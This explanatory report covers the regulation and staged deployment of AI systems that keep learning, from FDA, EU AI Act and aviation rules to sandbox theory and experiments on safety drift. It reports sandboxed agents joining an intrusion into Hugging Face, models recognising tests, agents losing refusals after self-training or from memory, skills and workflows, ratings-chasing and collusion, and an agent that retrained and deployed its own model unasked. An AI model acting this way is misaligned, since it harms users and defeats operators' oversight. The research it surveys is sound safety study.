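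Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) have existed since about 2020, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued the current version of its guidance in August 2025. They remain optional. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025, or 5.4%. The researchers could not determine why so few manufacturers use the plans.

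### Does any authorised device learn continuously?

The FDA's guidance allows in principle for "continuous learning", in which software updates automatically, and for changes that differ from one hospital or patient to another. The agency says it will consider such plans, but warns that they add complexity and suggests that manufacturers set firm limits on what an automatic update can do.

In practice, manufacturers freeze their models. Healthcare Dive described the AI devices on the US market as "locked" in its report on the 2024 guidance. According to *AEGIS*, a paper on governing adaptive medical AI, that was still generally true in 2026, when the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices. If there are exceptions, none has become well known. China goes further and forbids adaptive learning in devices in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation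 perspectives*, so an algorithm there must always give the same result for the same input.

The Congressional Research Service found that, as of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI. In August the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might assess such devices, and took comments until 19 October. The paper has no legal force, and the law firm Covington expects that formal policy could be months or years away.

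The FDA's ideas are close to staged deployment. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the agency modeled them on medical training, with its exams, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. The tests it suggests include shadow running. The agency would judge risk by how much harm a wrong answer could do and how independently the system acts, from offering information to acting without a clinician.

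The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device companies, notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but been reluctant to make it. It has good reason to be reluctant. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because no one has to report it. Closer monitoring would have to include regular measurement as well as complaints.

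### The EU AI Act on systems that keep learning

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so the definition covers systems that keep learning as well as those that don't. The Act's stricter rules apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness.

Article 15 requires the maker of a high-risk system that keeps learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will shape its future inputs ("feedback loops" in the Act). The article does not settle whether this covers the bank whose forecasts helped cause the defaults they predicted. The bank seems an obvious case, but it could argue that its forecasts were not biased because they were exactly right at the stable point.

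Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if it was unplanned and either affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Changes that the provider planned in its initial assessment and documented do not require a new one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, concludes that this exemption can cover learning from users in live operation, as long as the system stays within the limits that the provider assessed.

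*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be. CERRE sees this as a strategic choice for providers. A plan with wide limits takes more work at the start but avoids repeat assessments later. It could also become so broad that the assessment provides little information about the system people eventually use.

CERRE gives an example of a planned change to one AI system that could make another perform worse. A hospital uses one system to rate patients' risk before surgery. A second system, from a different company, monitors patients afterwards and sounds alarms more readily for those rated high-risk. The first company recalibrates its ratings on newer data, as its plan allows, which makes them more accurate for elderly patients. The ratings now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though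 nobody has changed it. Operators who measured only the first system during a staged release would judge the update a success.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in July 2026 and moved the start date for listed uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law also delayed duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety law by 12 months, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Those duties now start in August 2028.

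Under the EU's separate rules for medical devices, an update can also trigger a new assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes how the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. The reform would add change plans like the FDA's, but a plan can cover only changes the manufacturer foresees, and systems learn in use partly to handle situations nobody foresaw.

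### How AI companies release models and agents

Most general-purpose AI products fall outside these rules for high-risk systems, so their makers choose their own stages. CERRE describes three common ones. Companies put unreleased models on public comparison sites, where people vote for the better of two answers. They send some users of an existing product to the new version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. They also give selected business customers a private preview, which can reveal needs that general users never mention.

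Such trials have an unclear legal status in the EU. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing "in real-world conditions". CERRE warns that a strict reading would burden companies that update often, and a loose one would let them run much of a release as a test.

Anthropic and OpenAI both released adaptive products in stages in 2026. Anthropic gave dreaming a more tentative label than the simpler memory feature it builds on, and OpenAI continued to limit what dots could do as it made them available to more subscribers.

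These stages control exposure well, but they give weaker evidence about adaptation. A dot that has spent three months with one user has a memory that no other dot shares. OpenAI can learn a lot from the first users about how dots tend to develop, but their experience doesn't test the particular dot that a new subscriber will have by March. Cursor has an easier job with Composer because all Composer users share one series of checkpoints.

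### When early stages mislead

Staging helps if early failures are small, visible and reversible, and if the first users resemble the later ones. Tab's code suggestions meet these conditions fairly well, because a programmer can see a poor suggestion and reject it at once.

People who try a new product first are seldom typical. Suppose that older customers make up 10% of the retailer's business but only 1% of trial volunteers. A thousand sessions then include about ten with older customers, and if none of those fail, the operator can conclude only that the failure rate for that group is below 26%. Choosing participants at random, or deliberately including more from small groups, largely solves this for a fixed system, but an adaptive system also learns from its first users. If early volunteers enjoy experimenting and forgive mistakes, the assistant may learn to take more risks before cautious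 customers use it.

Early stages also lack attackers, because a system with 500 users offers little reward for working out how to cheat it. The coordinated abuse that Microsoft blamed for Tay's posts came after Microsoft had opened the chatbot to everyone on Twitter.

Frequent changes make staged deployment harder to manage. If a careful release takes two weeks, an operator can release 26 versions a year, compared with about 1,750 at Composer's fastest pace. Going slower gives each version a proper trial but leaves known faults in place for longer. A sensible compromise is to release small, familiar changes once they pass automated tests, and keep the full sequence of stages for changes that add a capability or alter how the system learns. This works only if the operator can tell the two kinds of change apart in advance, which is hard when the model's weights change.

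Limiting a system's powers can keep early failures small even when the task is dangerous, as the retailer does by capping refunds at $20. But the tighter the limits, the less the trial resembles later stages of deployment. A year of handling $20 refunds without error is little evidence of how the system will handle $2,000 refunds, which attract more determined fraud.

Higher stakes also require more evidence. If refunds are capped at *c*, then *n* refunds without a mistake show that the average loss per refund is below about 3*c*/*n*. With a $20 cap, 3,000 refunds without a mistake show that the average loss is below about two cents. To show the same under a $2,000 cap, the retailer would need 300,000 mistake-free refunds made under that cap. Large refunds are rarer than small ones, so the retailer might need years to collect them, and the assistant would have to stay much the same throughout.

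## Learning only in a sandbox and releasing a fixed system

A retailer that wants to see 300,000 refunds without a mistake needs an assistant that stays the same while it makes them. One way to get that is to separate learning from use:

1. The version in use records what happens but learns nothing from it.
2. Engineers check the records and use them to build or improve a sandbox, where a copy of the system learns.
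3. They stop the learning and test the result.
4. They release that version unchanged, and the cycle starts again.

A system that learns only in a sandbox still improves with experience, but people decide when the released version changes. Cursor's Composer comes close to this because each checkpoint is fixed, but it learns from users' reactions to its latest version in live use. Those users therefore encounter the bad results of its exploration, which would harm nobody in a sandbox.

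The proposal covers memory and instructions as well as weights, so a personal agent that keeps notes on its user would not qualify.

### The version tested is the version in use

The main advantage of releasing a fixed system is that changes to the system can't make its test results out of date. Evidence from use also accumulates. If an operator monitors 1,000 sessions every five hours and keeps one version in use for 90 days, it monitors 432,000 sessions of that version. If all of them are clean, the operator can infer that the version fails less than about once in 144,000 sessions. For a version replaced after five hours, 1,000 clean sessions would only support a limit of 0.3%, or about once in 333 sessions.

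A sandbox also gives operators the four powers they lack in an uncontrolled environment. A simulated aircraft can crash repeatedly without harm, so a learner can explore actions that would be unacceptable in flight. The released version can still make an irreversible error, but it no longer takes risks to learn.

None of this guarantees a good release, as the sycophantic update to GPT-4o showed.

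### Learned and learning AI in aviation

Civil aviation is the clearest example of this approach. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned AI", which finishes its training before use and then stays static, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in operation. The roadmap mentions ACAS X, the latest standard for aircraft collision avoidance systems, as a case where machine learning already contributes. Developers used machine learning to produce the risk models, which replaced an older design based on scenarios.

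A manufacturer can get learned AI approved as part of an aircraft's design. It can also collect data in service and train a better version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again. The FAA acknowledges that this work limits how often a manufacturer can issue updates.

The FAA has several reasons for treating learning AI separately. Nobody can qualify every version of a system that changes in operation, so the safety case would have to cover the learning process. The system might adapt in a way that makes it perform worse and weakens its original safety. It might also learn something inaccurate, or something that was true on a few flights but doesn't generalise. Aviation law relies on a designer who is responsible for the design, and the FAA's distinction depends on whether the algorithm is still under that designer's direct control. Pilots also need to know how a system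 normally behaves and how it fails.

The FAA regards AI that keeps learning after release as a research topic and does not rule it out permanently. It suggests that such systems may need new regulations, perhaps with active monitoring or repeated certification.

Freezing a model solves only part of the problem. Engineers can normally trace each part of an aircraft's software to a requirement it fulfils, but they cannot do this for the thousands of weights in a neural network. The FAA therefore considers its existing software guidance inadequate even for AI that stops learning before release. It proposes extensive stress testing and wants companies to gain experience first in lower-risk settings, such as experimental aircraft and small drones.

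### Does European guidance cover learning in operation?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has so far written its guidance for frozen models. Its first concept paper, Soudain's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* (2021), covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The second, EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024), applies to models that are "frozen" at the time of approval and explicitly excludes online learning (learning in operation). A company seeking approval for a system that learns online would therefore have no guidance to follow, although the exclusion does not ban such systems.

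EASA will not at first accept even frozen machine learning models in components that need the two highest levels of assurance, which broadly correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failures.

AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025 and opened them to three months of consultation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular fields of aviation. EASA's summary of the proposal does not mention learning during operation. But the terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on the 2024 paper, so the rules probably assume a frozen model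 too.

EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a proposed third concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and operations with no person present. Neither addition implies that a system will learn in operation, since engineers can train a model by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before approval. The announcement leaves open whether online learning is still excluded, so the 2024 exclusion remains the agency's clearest statement on the subject. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows this phase of the work continuing until 2027.

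In a 2026 paper for other aviation authorities, EASA also asks for evidence that a system works within its "declared operational domain", the conditions its designers say it can handle. Aircraft designers can describe most of those conditions, such as altitude and weather, but nobody can write a comparable list for a personal agent that reads strangers' email.

### What a simulator leaves out

Small physical differences can defeat a policy that looked perfect in simulation. Suppose that a warehouse robot moves at 3 metres per second and learns when to brake for a shelf. Its stopping distance is

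*v*² ÷ (2*μg*),

where *v* is its speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and *μ* measures the floor's grip. The simulator sets *μ* at 0.6, which gives a distance of 0.77 metres, so the robot learns to brake 0.8 metres from the shelf. It never crashes in testing. On a dusty floor with *μ* = 0.4 it would need 1.15 metres, and it hits the shelf at more than half its original speed.

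Engineers often vary the simulator's settings during training to deal with this. If *μ* ranges from 0.3 to 0.8, the robot learns to brake a little over 1.5 metres away. It then loses some time on clean floors and is still unprepared for spilled oil. Wear poses a similar problem, because engineers could add rust to a simulated pendulum only after somebody had noticed and measured it. Until the next release, the version in use may perform worse than it should.

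People are harder to simulate than floors, as Cursor found, and records of real use help only partly. If the retailer's old assistant offered a repair in one complaint out of 1,000, then 30,000 complaints contain about 30 examples of customers' reactions to that offer. If it never offered a repair, the simulated reactions have to be guesses, which a learner may then exploit. For example, if simulated customers always accept a repair, the new version will offer repairs to everyone. Old records also can't show how people will react to a new version, just as the bank's could not show how borrowers would respond to new interest rates.

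### Recognising a test, and getting out of one

A fixed system can still behave differently in testing and in use because its inputs differ, even though its weights stay the same. For example, a simulated inbox might contain only invented companies, or every bank balance might be a round number. Training in that sandbox shapes how the system behaves when those signs of simulation are present, but its behaviour when they are absent is less certain.

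Software doesn't need to be intelligent to behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that its engineers had deliberately designed to recognise laboratory emissions tests and turn on the full pollution controls only then. A language model can learn a similar distinction in training without anyone intending it, if good conduct is rewarded only when a test is recognisable. One reason to build tests from real conversations is that realistic tests are harder to recognise.

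A sandbox can also fail to contain the system inside it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating in isolated computing environments took part in an intrusion into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Brennan, Lo and Zhao recount in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026). An operator therefore has to test the sandbox as well as the system. A realistic sandbox is harder to isolate, because an agent can practise with real customers only if it is connected to them.

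### Why a sandbox can favour the wrong policy

Even a perfectly sealed sandbox can produce bad behaviour if its scoring leaves something out. Brennan and colleagues analyse this with a mathematical model of selection, the process at issue in the debate over evolvable AI.

They consider a lineage, meaning a population of copies of one agent. In each generation, every copy faces the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. For example, if someone asks an assistant for a confidential document, it can send the document or withhold it. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took that action leaves *m* copies in the next generation, and the others leave none.

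Suppose that the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in the other 20%. If a share *f* of the copies does the task, the lineage grows by a factor of *mf* in a task generation and *m*(1 − *f*) in a conduct generation. Its average growth, measured in logarithms, is

log *m* + 0.8 log *f* + 0.2 log(1 − *f*).

This is highest when 0.8/*f* = 0.2/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.8. The lineage grows fastest by matching the frequencies of the rewards. Each copy then succeeds with probability

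0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%,

although it would succeed 80% of the time by always doing the task. The table follows 1,000 copies through eight task generations and two conduct generations, with *m* = 2.

| Share of copies doing the task | Chance that a copy succeeds | Copies after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 80% | 68% | About 6,900 |
| 90% | 74% | About 4,400 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

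Always doing the task is best for a single copy, but it ends the lineage. All copies in a generation face the same outcome, so the first conduct generation eliminates every one. If the environment drew a separate outcome for each copy, a lineage that always did the task would grow fastest.

Growth is highest when the share of copies that do the task equals the reward frequency *p*, so the best share for growth is zero where people never reward the task. This does not mean that an assistant ought to break a rule 80% of the time. Brennan and colleagues stress that selection favours whatever the environment rewards, which may differ from what people ought to value.

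Many sandboxes have an automatic scorer that checks only whether the agent completed the task. In these sandboxes, *p* is 1, and the fastest-growing lineage always does the task. In the 80/20 environment, that lineage would last five generations on average. A perfect sandbox score is therefore no evidence of good conduct after release, and freezing the system preserves the policy that the sandbox favoured. The lineage's extinction does little to protect the operator, since copies disappear only after they have broken the rule.

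Adding a fixed weight for good conduct gives limited protection, because a valuable enough task always outweighs the rule. In one study, a policy weighs the value of the task against the importance of the rule, using the weights that best fit people's judgements across 144 situations. For a rule of importance 2.5, which people never want broken, the policy breaks it about 0.5% of the time if the task is worth 1, 29% if it is worth 3 and 97% if it is worth 5.

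### How later sandbox training undoes good conduct

A third policy learns how often each action earns a reward in each situation. If it starts with no strong expectation and people have rewarded the task *k* times out of *n*, it does the task with probability

(1 + *k*) ÷ (2 + *n*).

Over time this approaches the frequency with which people reward the task. Brennan and colleagues call the process socialization.

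Suppose that people have rewarded conduct 100 times out of 100, so the chance of a violation is 1 in 102. If engineers then train the agent further in a sandbox that rewards only the task, the chance rises to 11 in 112, or almost 10%, after 10 rounds and to 50% after 100.

| Earlier lessons from people | Sandbox rounds until half the copies break the rule | Rounds until a first violation is more likely than not |
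|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Any number, if each new lesson replaces a tenth of what came before | At most 7 | At most 5 |

The last column assumes that someone checks one copy per round. The time to the first violation grows only with the square root of the number of lessons, so a hundred times as many lessons delay it less than tenfold. Checking more copies shortens that time. With 1,000 earlier lessons and 100 copies under observation, a violation is more likely than not by the fourth round.

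A system fixed at release also can't learn from lessons people give it afterward. After 100 rounds of task-only training, an agent with no earlier lessons from people breaks the rule 99% of the time. If it kept learning, about 100 lessons would bring that down to half. A fixed system would stay at 99% until the next release.

Brennan and colleagues recommend that a system continue learning from people after deployment. An operator who wants a fixed release could instead include people's judgements in the sandbox, and keep earlier judgements in the training data each time the cycle repeats.

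### Results from small neural networks

The researchers tested these predictions with small neural networks that took the value of the task and the importance of the rule as inputs and output a probability of doing the task. Some networks learned to predict which action people would reward. Others used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, to learn to repeat their own rewarded actions. Networks of each kind trained on either their whole history or only the newest observation.

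All the networks first trained for 20,000 generations on rewards that followed people's judgements, then for 3,000 in a task-only sandbox, about 21 per situation. The predicting network that kept its history made trade-offs close to people's, and by the end of the sandbox phase it broke absolute rules 12% of the time. The one that trained only on new observations broke them more than 97% of the time after three or four sandbox rounds per situation.

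REINFORCE with a full history never broke an absolute rule in the sandbox. But where people sometimes rewarded each action, it moved towards always choosing the more popular one. It also followed rules less reliably outside its training range. Before the sandbox phase, the researchers tested it on tasks worth twice as much as any in its training, and it broke a rule of importance 2.5 with probability 69%. It had followed that rule every time within the training range.

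An operator could run the same test on any system before release by keeping the rule constant and raising the value of the task well beyond anything in training. The networks are tiny, though, and nobody has yet shown that language models behave the same way. The paper proposes an experiment to test whether they do.

### Learned conduct and fixed prohibitions

A prohibition removes the task action from a situation, so later training cannot undo it. In the model, a prohibition is the extreme case of a strong initial expectation that people will never reward the task. The table compares three starting points over 139 encounters with one situation. In the third column, a single violation ends the deployment. In the last column, the designer was wrong about the rule, and people reward the task 5% of the time.

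| Starting point | Expected violations by one copy, if the rule is right | Chance that 100 copies survive, if the rule is right | Chance that 100 copies survive, if the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strong expectation | 4.5 | Below 0.01% | 92% |
| Strong expectation against the task | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

Brennan and colleagues conclude that designers should build in a prohibition on an action when they are sure that people never want it. In other cases, designers should let the system learn, starting with an expectation as strong as their own confidence. Barrington's ban on mass killing clearly belongs in the first group. Most rules about sharing documents do not, because people sometimes have good reasons to make exceptions.

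The figures for mistaken rules rest on the harsh assumption that a copy disappears if it refuses a rewarded task. A real customer who is refused unnecessarily may complain and keep using the product. The researchers show that if refusing copies can survive, always following the rule may be best even when people occasionally reward the task. Strict rules are then much less of a disadvantage than the table suggests.

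The matching result also requires every copy to face the same outcome and the population to be very large. The model assumes that an agent can tell which situation it is in and observes rewards accurately, so it cannot represent an agent that deceives its evaluators or exploits a flaw in the scoring. It allows only two actions, whereas a real assistant could ask why someone needs the document or refer the request to the document's owner, which might avoid both the violation and the unnecessary refusal.

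## Does learning in use weaken safe behaviour? The experiments

Brennan and colleagues worked with networks far smaller than a language model. Since 2025, other researchers have repeatedly found safety drift, a gradual loss of safe behaviour as a system adapts, in agents built on the kinds of models that companies sell. It is hard to tell from their results how common drift would be in ordinary use, because most of the agents learned from feedback on whether they had finished a task, not on whether they had done it safely.

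Most of the experiments measure a refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that an agent declines, and an attack success rate, which is the share that it carries out. The two may not add up to 100%, because an agent may attempt a harmful task and fail.

### Retraining on a model's own work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow. For weights they used Absolute Zero, a method in which one model invents programming problems, tries to solve them and learns from whether its code gives the right result. Every version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, that they tested gave fewer safe answers after this training than before, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Some of these versions were "base" models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, so they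 had less safe behaviour to lose. In runs that the researchers tested every ten steps, safety fell gradually over 200 steps.

An agent that operates a computer initially refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites. After it practised on increasingly difficult tasks, which it generated from its own recent failures, it followed the instructions and clicked on the sites.

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports a similar loss in models that started out safe. Before self-training, models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families refused 96–99% of harmful requests. Their refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within 200 steps and were about 70–75% after 500. The paper's prediction that longer training would do further damage gets little support from its results, because refusal rates had levelled off by the end.

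Shao and colleagues suspect that safety training is so shallow that later training easily wears it away. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that even fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can weaken it. A company that retrains a model in its own laboratory therefore runs the same risk as one whose system learns in use, but it can test the retrained model before anyone relies on it.

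A short round of safety training after the self-training helped only a little. It raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still lower than before the self-training.

### Memories of harmless tasks

Products such as ChatGPT and OpenAI's dots adapt largely through memory, so experiments on memory are closer to what people now use. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave harmless web and household tasks to agents built on seven models. The agents stored short lessons from these tasks and retrieved the three most relevant ones for each new task, while the models' weights stayed fixed. The researchers then tested the agents on three benchmarks of harmful requests. Attack success rose for every model on every benchmark, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

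A longer prompt can itself change how a model behaves. To check for this, the researchers removed the lessons and made the agent's ordinary instructions longer by the same amount. The table shows the share of harmful web tasks that agents carried out while continuing to store lessons.

| Model | No lessons | Lessons from harmless tasks | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
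| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the content of the lessons made the agents less safe. Lessons from completed tasks teach an agent how to act but not when to hold back, and retrieving more of them made the agents less safe. Part of the rise in failures has a less worrying explanation, however. In the household tests, the researchers traced between 18% and 39% of the new failures, depending on the model, to lessons that had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. Those agents may have been just as willing to act unsafely before the lessons but less able to do so.

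No model returned to its original level of safety, and in runs of more than 800 steps safety continued to decline. If each step is one task, an assistant that handles 20 tasks a day would reach 800 steps in about six weeks. Storing refusals of harmful requests alongside the other lessons considerably reduced the decline, but the agents then began to refuse harmless requests as well.

Shao and colleagues found a larger effect in a coding agent that ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a standard set of software repairs three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. It was then given 160 requests for malicious code. Without the strategies, it had refused 159 and carried out one. With them, it refused 87 and carried out 33. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised refusals to 107 and cut the number of requests it carried out to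 21. This experiment had no control for the length of the prompt, so it is weaker evidence about what caused the change.

Memory can also lead an agent to chase good ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 case histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each listing past actions and the feedback they had earned. In one, a medical agent learned to offer reassurance and told a gunshot victim to breathe deeply. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed such histories against the interests of the user or the company in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the histories. The researchers designed the histories to make a bad action look successful, so the figure measures how easily a misleading history can sway a model, not how often one would arise.

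In another experiment, a customer service agent built up its own history over 100 simulated conversations. Its behaviour stayed steady until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. An operator who tested the agent at round 50 would have had no warning. The test used only ten questions at each stage, so the exact timing is unreliable, but the result shows that drift can be sudden.

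### Tools, skills and workflows

An agent that saves its own code can carry a mistake into later work. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in a pair was harmless, such as writing a tool to unpack an archive, and the second required similar work on a file that might contain a trap. On average the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. About half of these failures came from flaws in the saved tool and the rest from careless use of a sound tool.

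This is good evidence that agents write insecure software but poor evidence that saving the software makes them less safe, because the researchers did not compare these agents with others that wrote new code each time. The researchers also tested whether agents would refuse tools from the internet with malicious code hidden inside. The best model refused only 7% of them, or 69% when instructed to check for danger. The same objection applies to this test, because a fixed agent that installs software needs the same vigilance.

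A workflow is the sequence of steps in which an agent calls its model. Shao and colleagues used software that revised a coding agent's workflow 20 times and kept the version that scored best on ordinary programming problems. The agent refused 58 of 160 requests for malicious code before the change and nine afterwards. The new workflow appeared harmless, as it only had the agent request three answers from the model and combine them, favouring the more detailed ones.

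A rough calculation suggests how this could happen without any change in the model. If each answer were a refusal 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be refusals only

0.363³ = 4.8%

of the time, close to the 5.6% that the researchers measured. Real refusals are not independent, since some requests are more obviously harmful than others. But the example shows why an operator has to retest the whole agent after a change to its workflow. Telling the agent to consider safety when it combined the answers reduced attack success only from 83.1% to 77.5%.

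Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied how harmful habits carry over from one task to another through saved skills, which are written procedures that an agent can reuse. They erased everything except these skills between tasks. In their main example, a user asks a coding agent to add a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard scripts in a new copy of the project, and the agent installs the script that leaks the files. Without the saved skill, it handles the same request safely.

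The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-writing methods, all on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. Every combination saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm with them in a new session containing only harmless tasks. But an attacker had written half the tasks the agents learned from, and the researchers kept only kinds of attack that had worked in trial runs. The results show that one bad user can affect later users of a shared skill library, but not how often ordinary users would have that effect.

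One remedy that worked well in this experiment used a second program to find unsafe steps in each new skill and delete or narrow them. The software also considered the remaining risk when it chose skills for later tasks. On the OpenClaw agent, this cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. It also removed some steps that later tasks needed, so the researchers built a less strict version that cut harm by 16 percentage points and kept nearly all of the agent's usefulness.

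### Adapting agents and their unchanging twins

An agent can behave differently on two attempts at the same task even if it has learned nothing. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore paired each adapting agent with a copy that could not change. Both worked as personal assistants to a fictional user, with 89 files of data such as email, calendars, health records and finances.

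Each of the 48 sequences began with five tasks in which the user wanted ordinary improvements, such as more complete answers. The adapting agent could revise one part of itself: its standing instructions, its way of handling memory, or its tools and skills. The researchers then switched off learning and gave both agents five safety tests that they could complete without doing anything unsafe.

Across three models, the adapting agents failed 316 of 720 tests in a way that a judge traced to their earlier changes, and the fixed agents failed none. This contrast is much less impressive than it sounds, because software had repeatedly revised the tests to find versions that the adapting agent would fail and the fixed agent would pass. Das and colleagues say that the cases they found may not be representative.

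Their count of every version the software tried is more informative. Over 3,435 attempts each, the adapting agents failed 1,105 times (32.2%) and the fixed agents 833 times (24.3%). Both failed the same test 591 times, only the adapting agent failed 514 times, and only the fixed agent failed 242 times. This count probably still overstates the difference, because the search favoured tests that separated the two. Many attempts were also revisions of one another, so the reported statistical significance is overstated. The finding that adapting agents fail more often is believable, partly because Zhao and colleagues found the same thing without searching for failures.

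Agents that could change their tools and skills failed most often, on 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for those that changed their instructions and 37.1% for those that changed how they handled memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only if somebody asked it to. In another case, a rule that suited one task became a rule for all future tasks. However, the adapting agents completed more of the selected tests than the fixed ones, 47.2% compared with 35.7%.

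Das and colleagues also tested a monitor that read the written reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5, for signs of an unresolved risk. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of harmful outputs when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when it had changed its tools, because the danger could be in the tool's code and not appear in the reasoning. Harmful outputs were also unusually common in this sample. If only 1% of an assistant's outputs were harmful, the same error rates would produce about 14 false alarms for every correct alarm.

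### When experience rewards the wrong habit

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, argue that an agent can abandon trained behaviour once experience gives it enough evidence that something else pays better. They first posted the paper in October 2025. In one test, agents solved mathematics problems either with a coding tool, which cost 0.7 points, or by unaided reasoning, which cost 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth its extra cost on a hard problem if it raised the chance of success by more than

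0.5 ÷ 5 = 10

percentage points. On an easy problem it had to add about 42.

This reward scheme was reasonable. The agents went wrong because they had seen an unrepresentative run of easy problems, which rarely required the tool. After five easy problems, a small Qwen3 model that the researchers had trained to use the tool used it on only 17.2% of hard problems, down from 57.3%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The same model without that training also used the tool less, but its accuracy fell only from 54.8% to 50.3%. GPT-4.1-mini also became less accurate. Skipping a calculation is not misconduct, but an agent could learn to skip a safety check in the same way after many tasks in which the check found nothing.

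In another test, eight agents chose whether to collude and could see what all the others had done in earlier rounds. Each colluder's capital rose by 20% if enough agents colluded and fell by 20% if too few did, while agents that stayed out kept what they had. Colluding therefore raised an agent's capital on average whenever success was more likely than not. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion grew over three rounds, even among agents trained to avoid it. When six or eight were needed, early failures often reduced collusion almost to zero.

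The game was designed so that agents could gain from misconduct, and its results show that imitation spreads whatever behaviour has recently worked, good or bad. All of these agents learned from a history in their prompts, so deleting the history would have removed the effect. An operator who finds the problem could therefore fix it much more easily than one who has retrained a model's weights.

### An agent that retrained its own model

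In the experiments so far, the researchers decided which parts of an agent could change. The security company Irregular tested whether an agent would change itself without being told to. In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, a coding agent maintained an application that ran on the same model as the agent itself. The application was giving wrong answers, and the researchers asked the agent to make it handle users' requests correctly. The agent traced the fault to the shared model. Without being told to train or replace anything, it retrained the model and put the new version into service for both the application and future copies of itself.

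Agents were more likely to propose retraining if they had access to the model's weights and to training tools, and less likely if the application had an obvious fix. Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they did not reliably complete the change. Irregular also showed that a model retrained this way could repeat sensitive information without access to the original source, and that the retraining could remove a refusal the model had learned earlier.

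The researchers had given the agent everything it needed to retrain the model, and most agents cannot access the weights of the model they run on. Retraining is also a legitimate way to repair software, so the agent was arguably doing its job. The result still matters because a model that the operator regarded as fixed became adaptive through routine maintenance, without the operator deciding to run an adaptive system. Irregular recommends that operators decide separately whether an agent may modify the model and whether the modified version may go into use.

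### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

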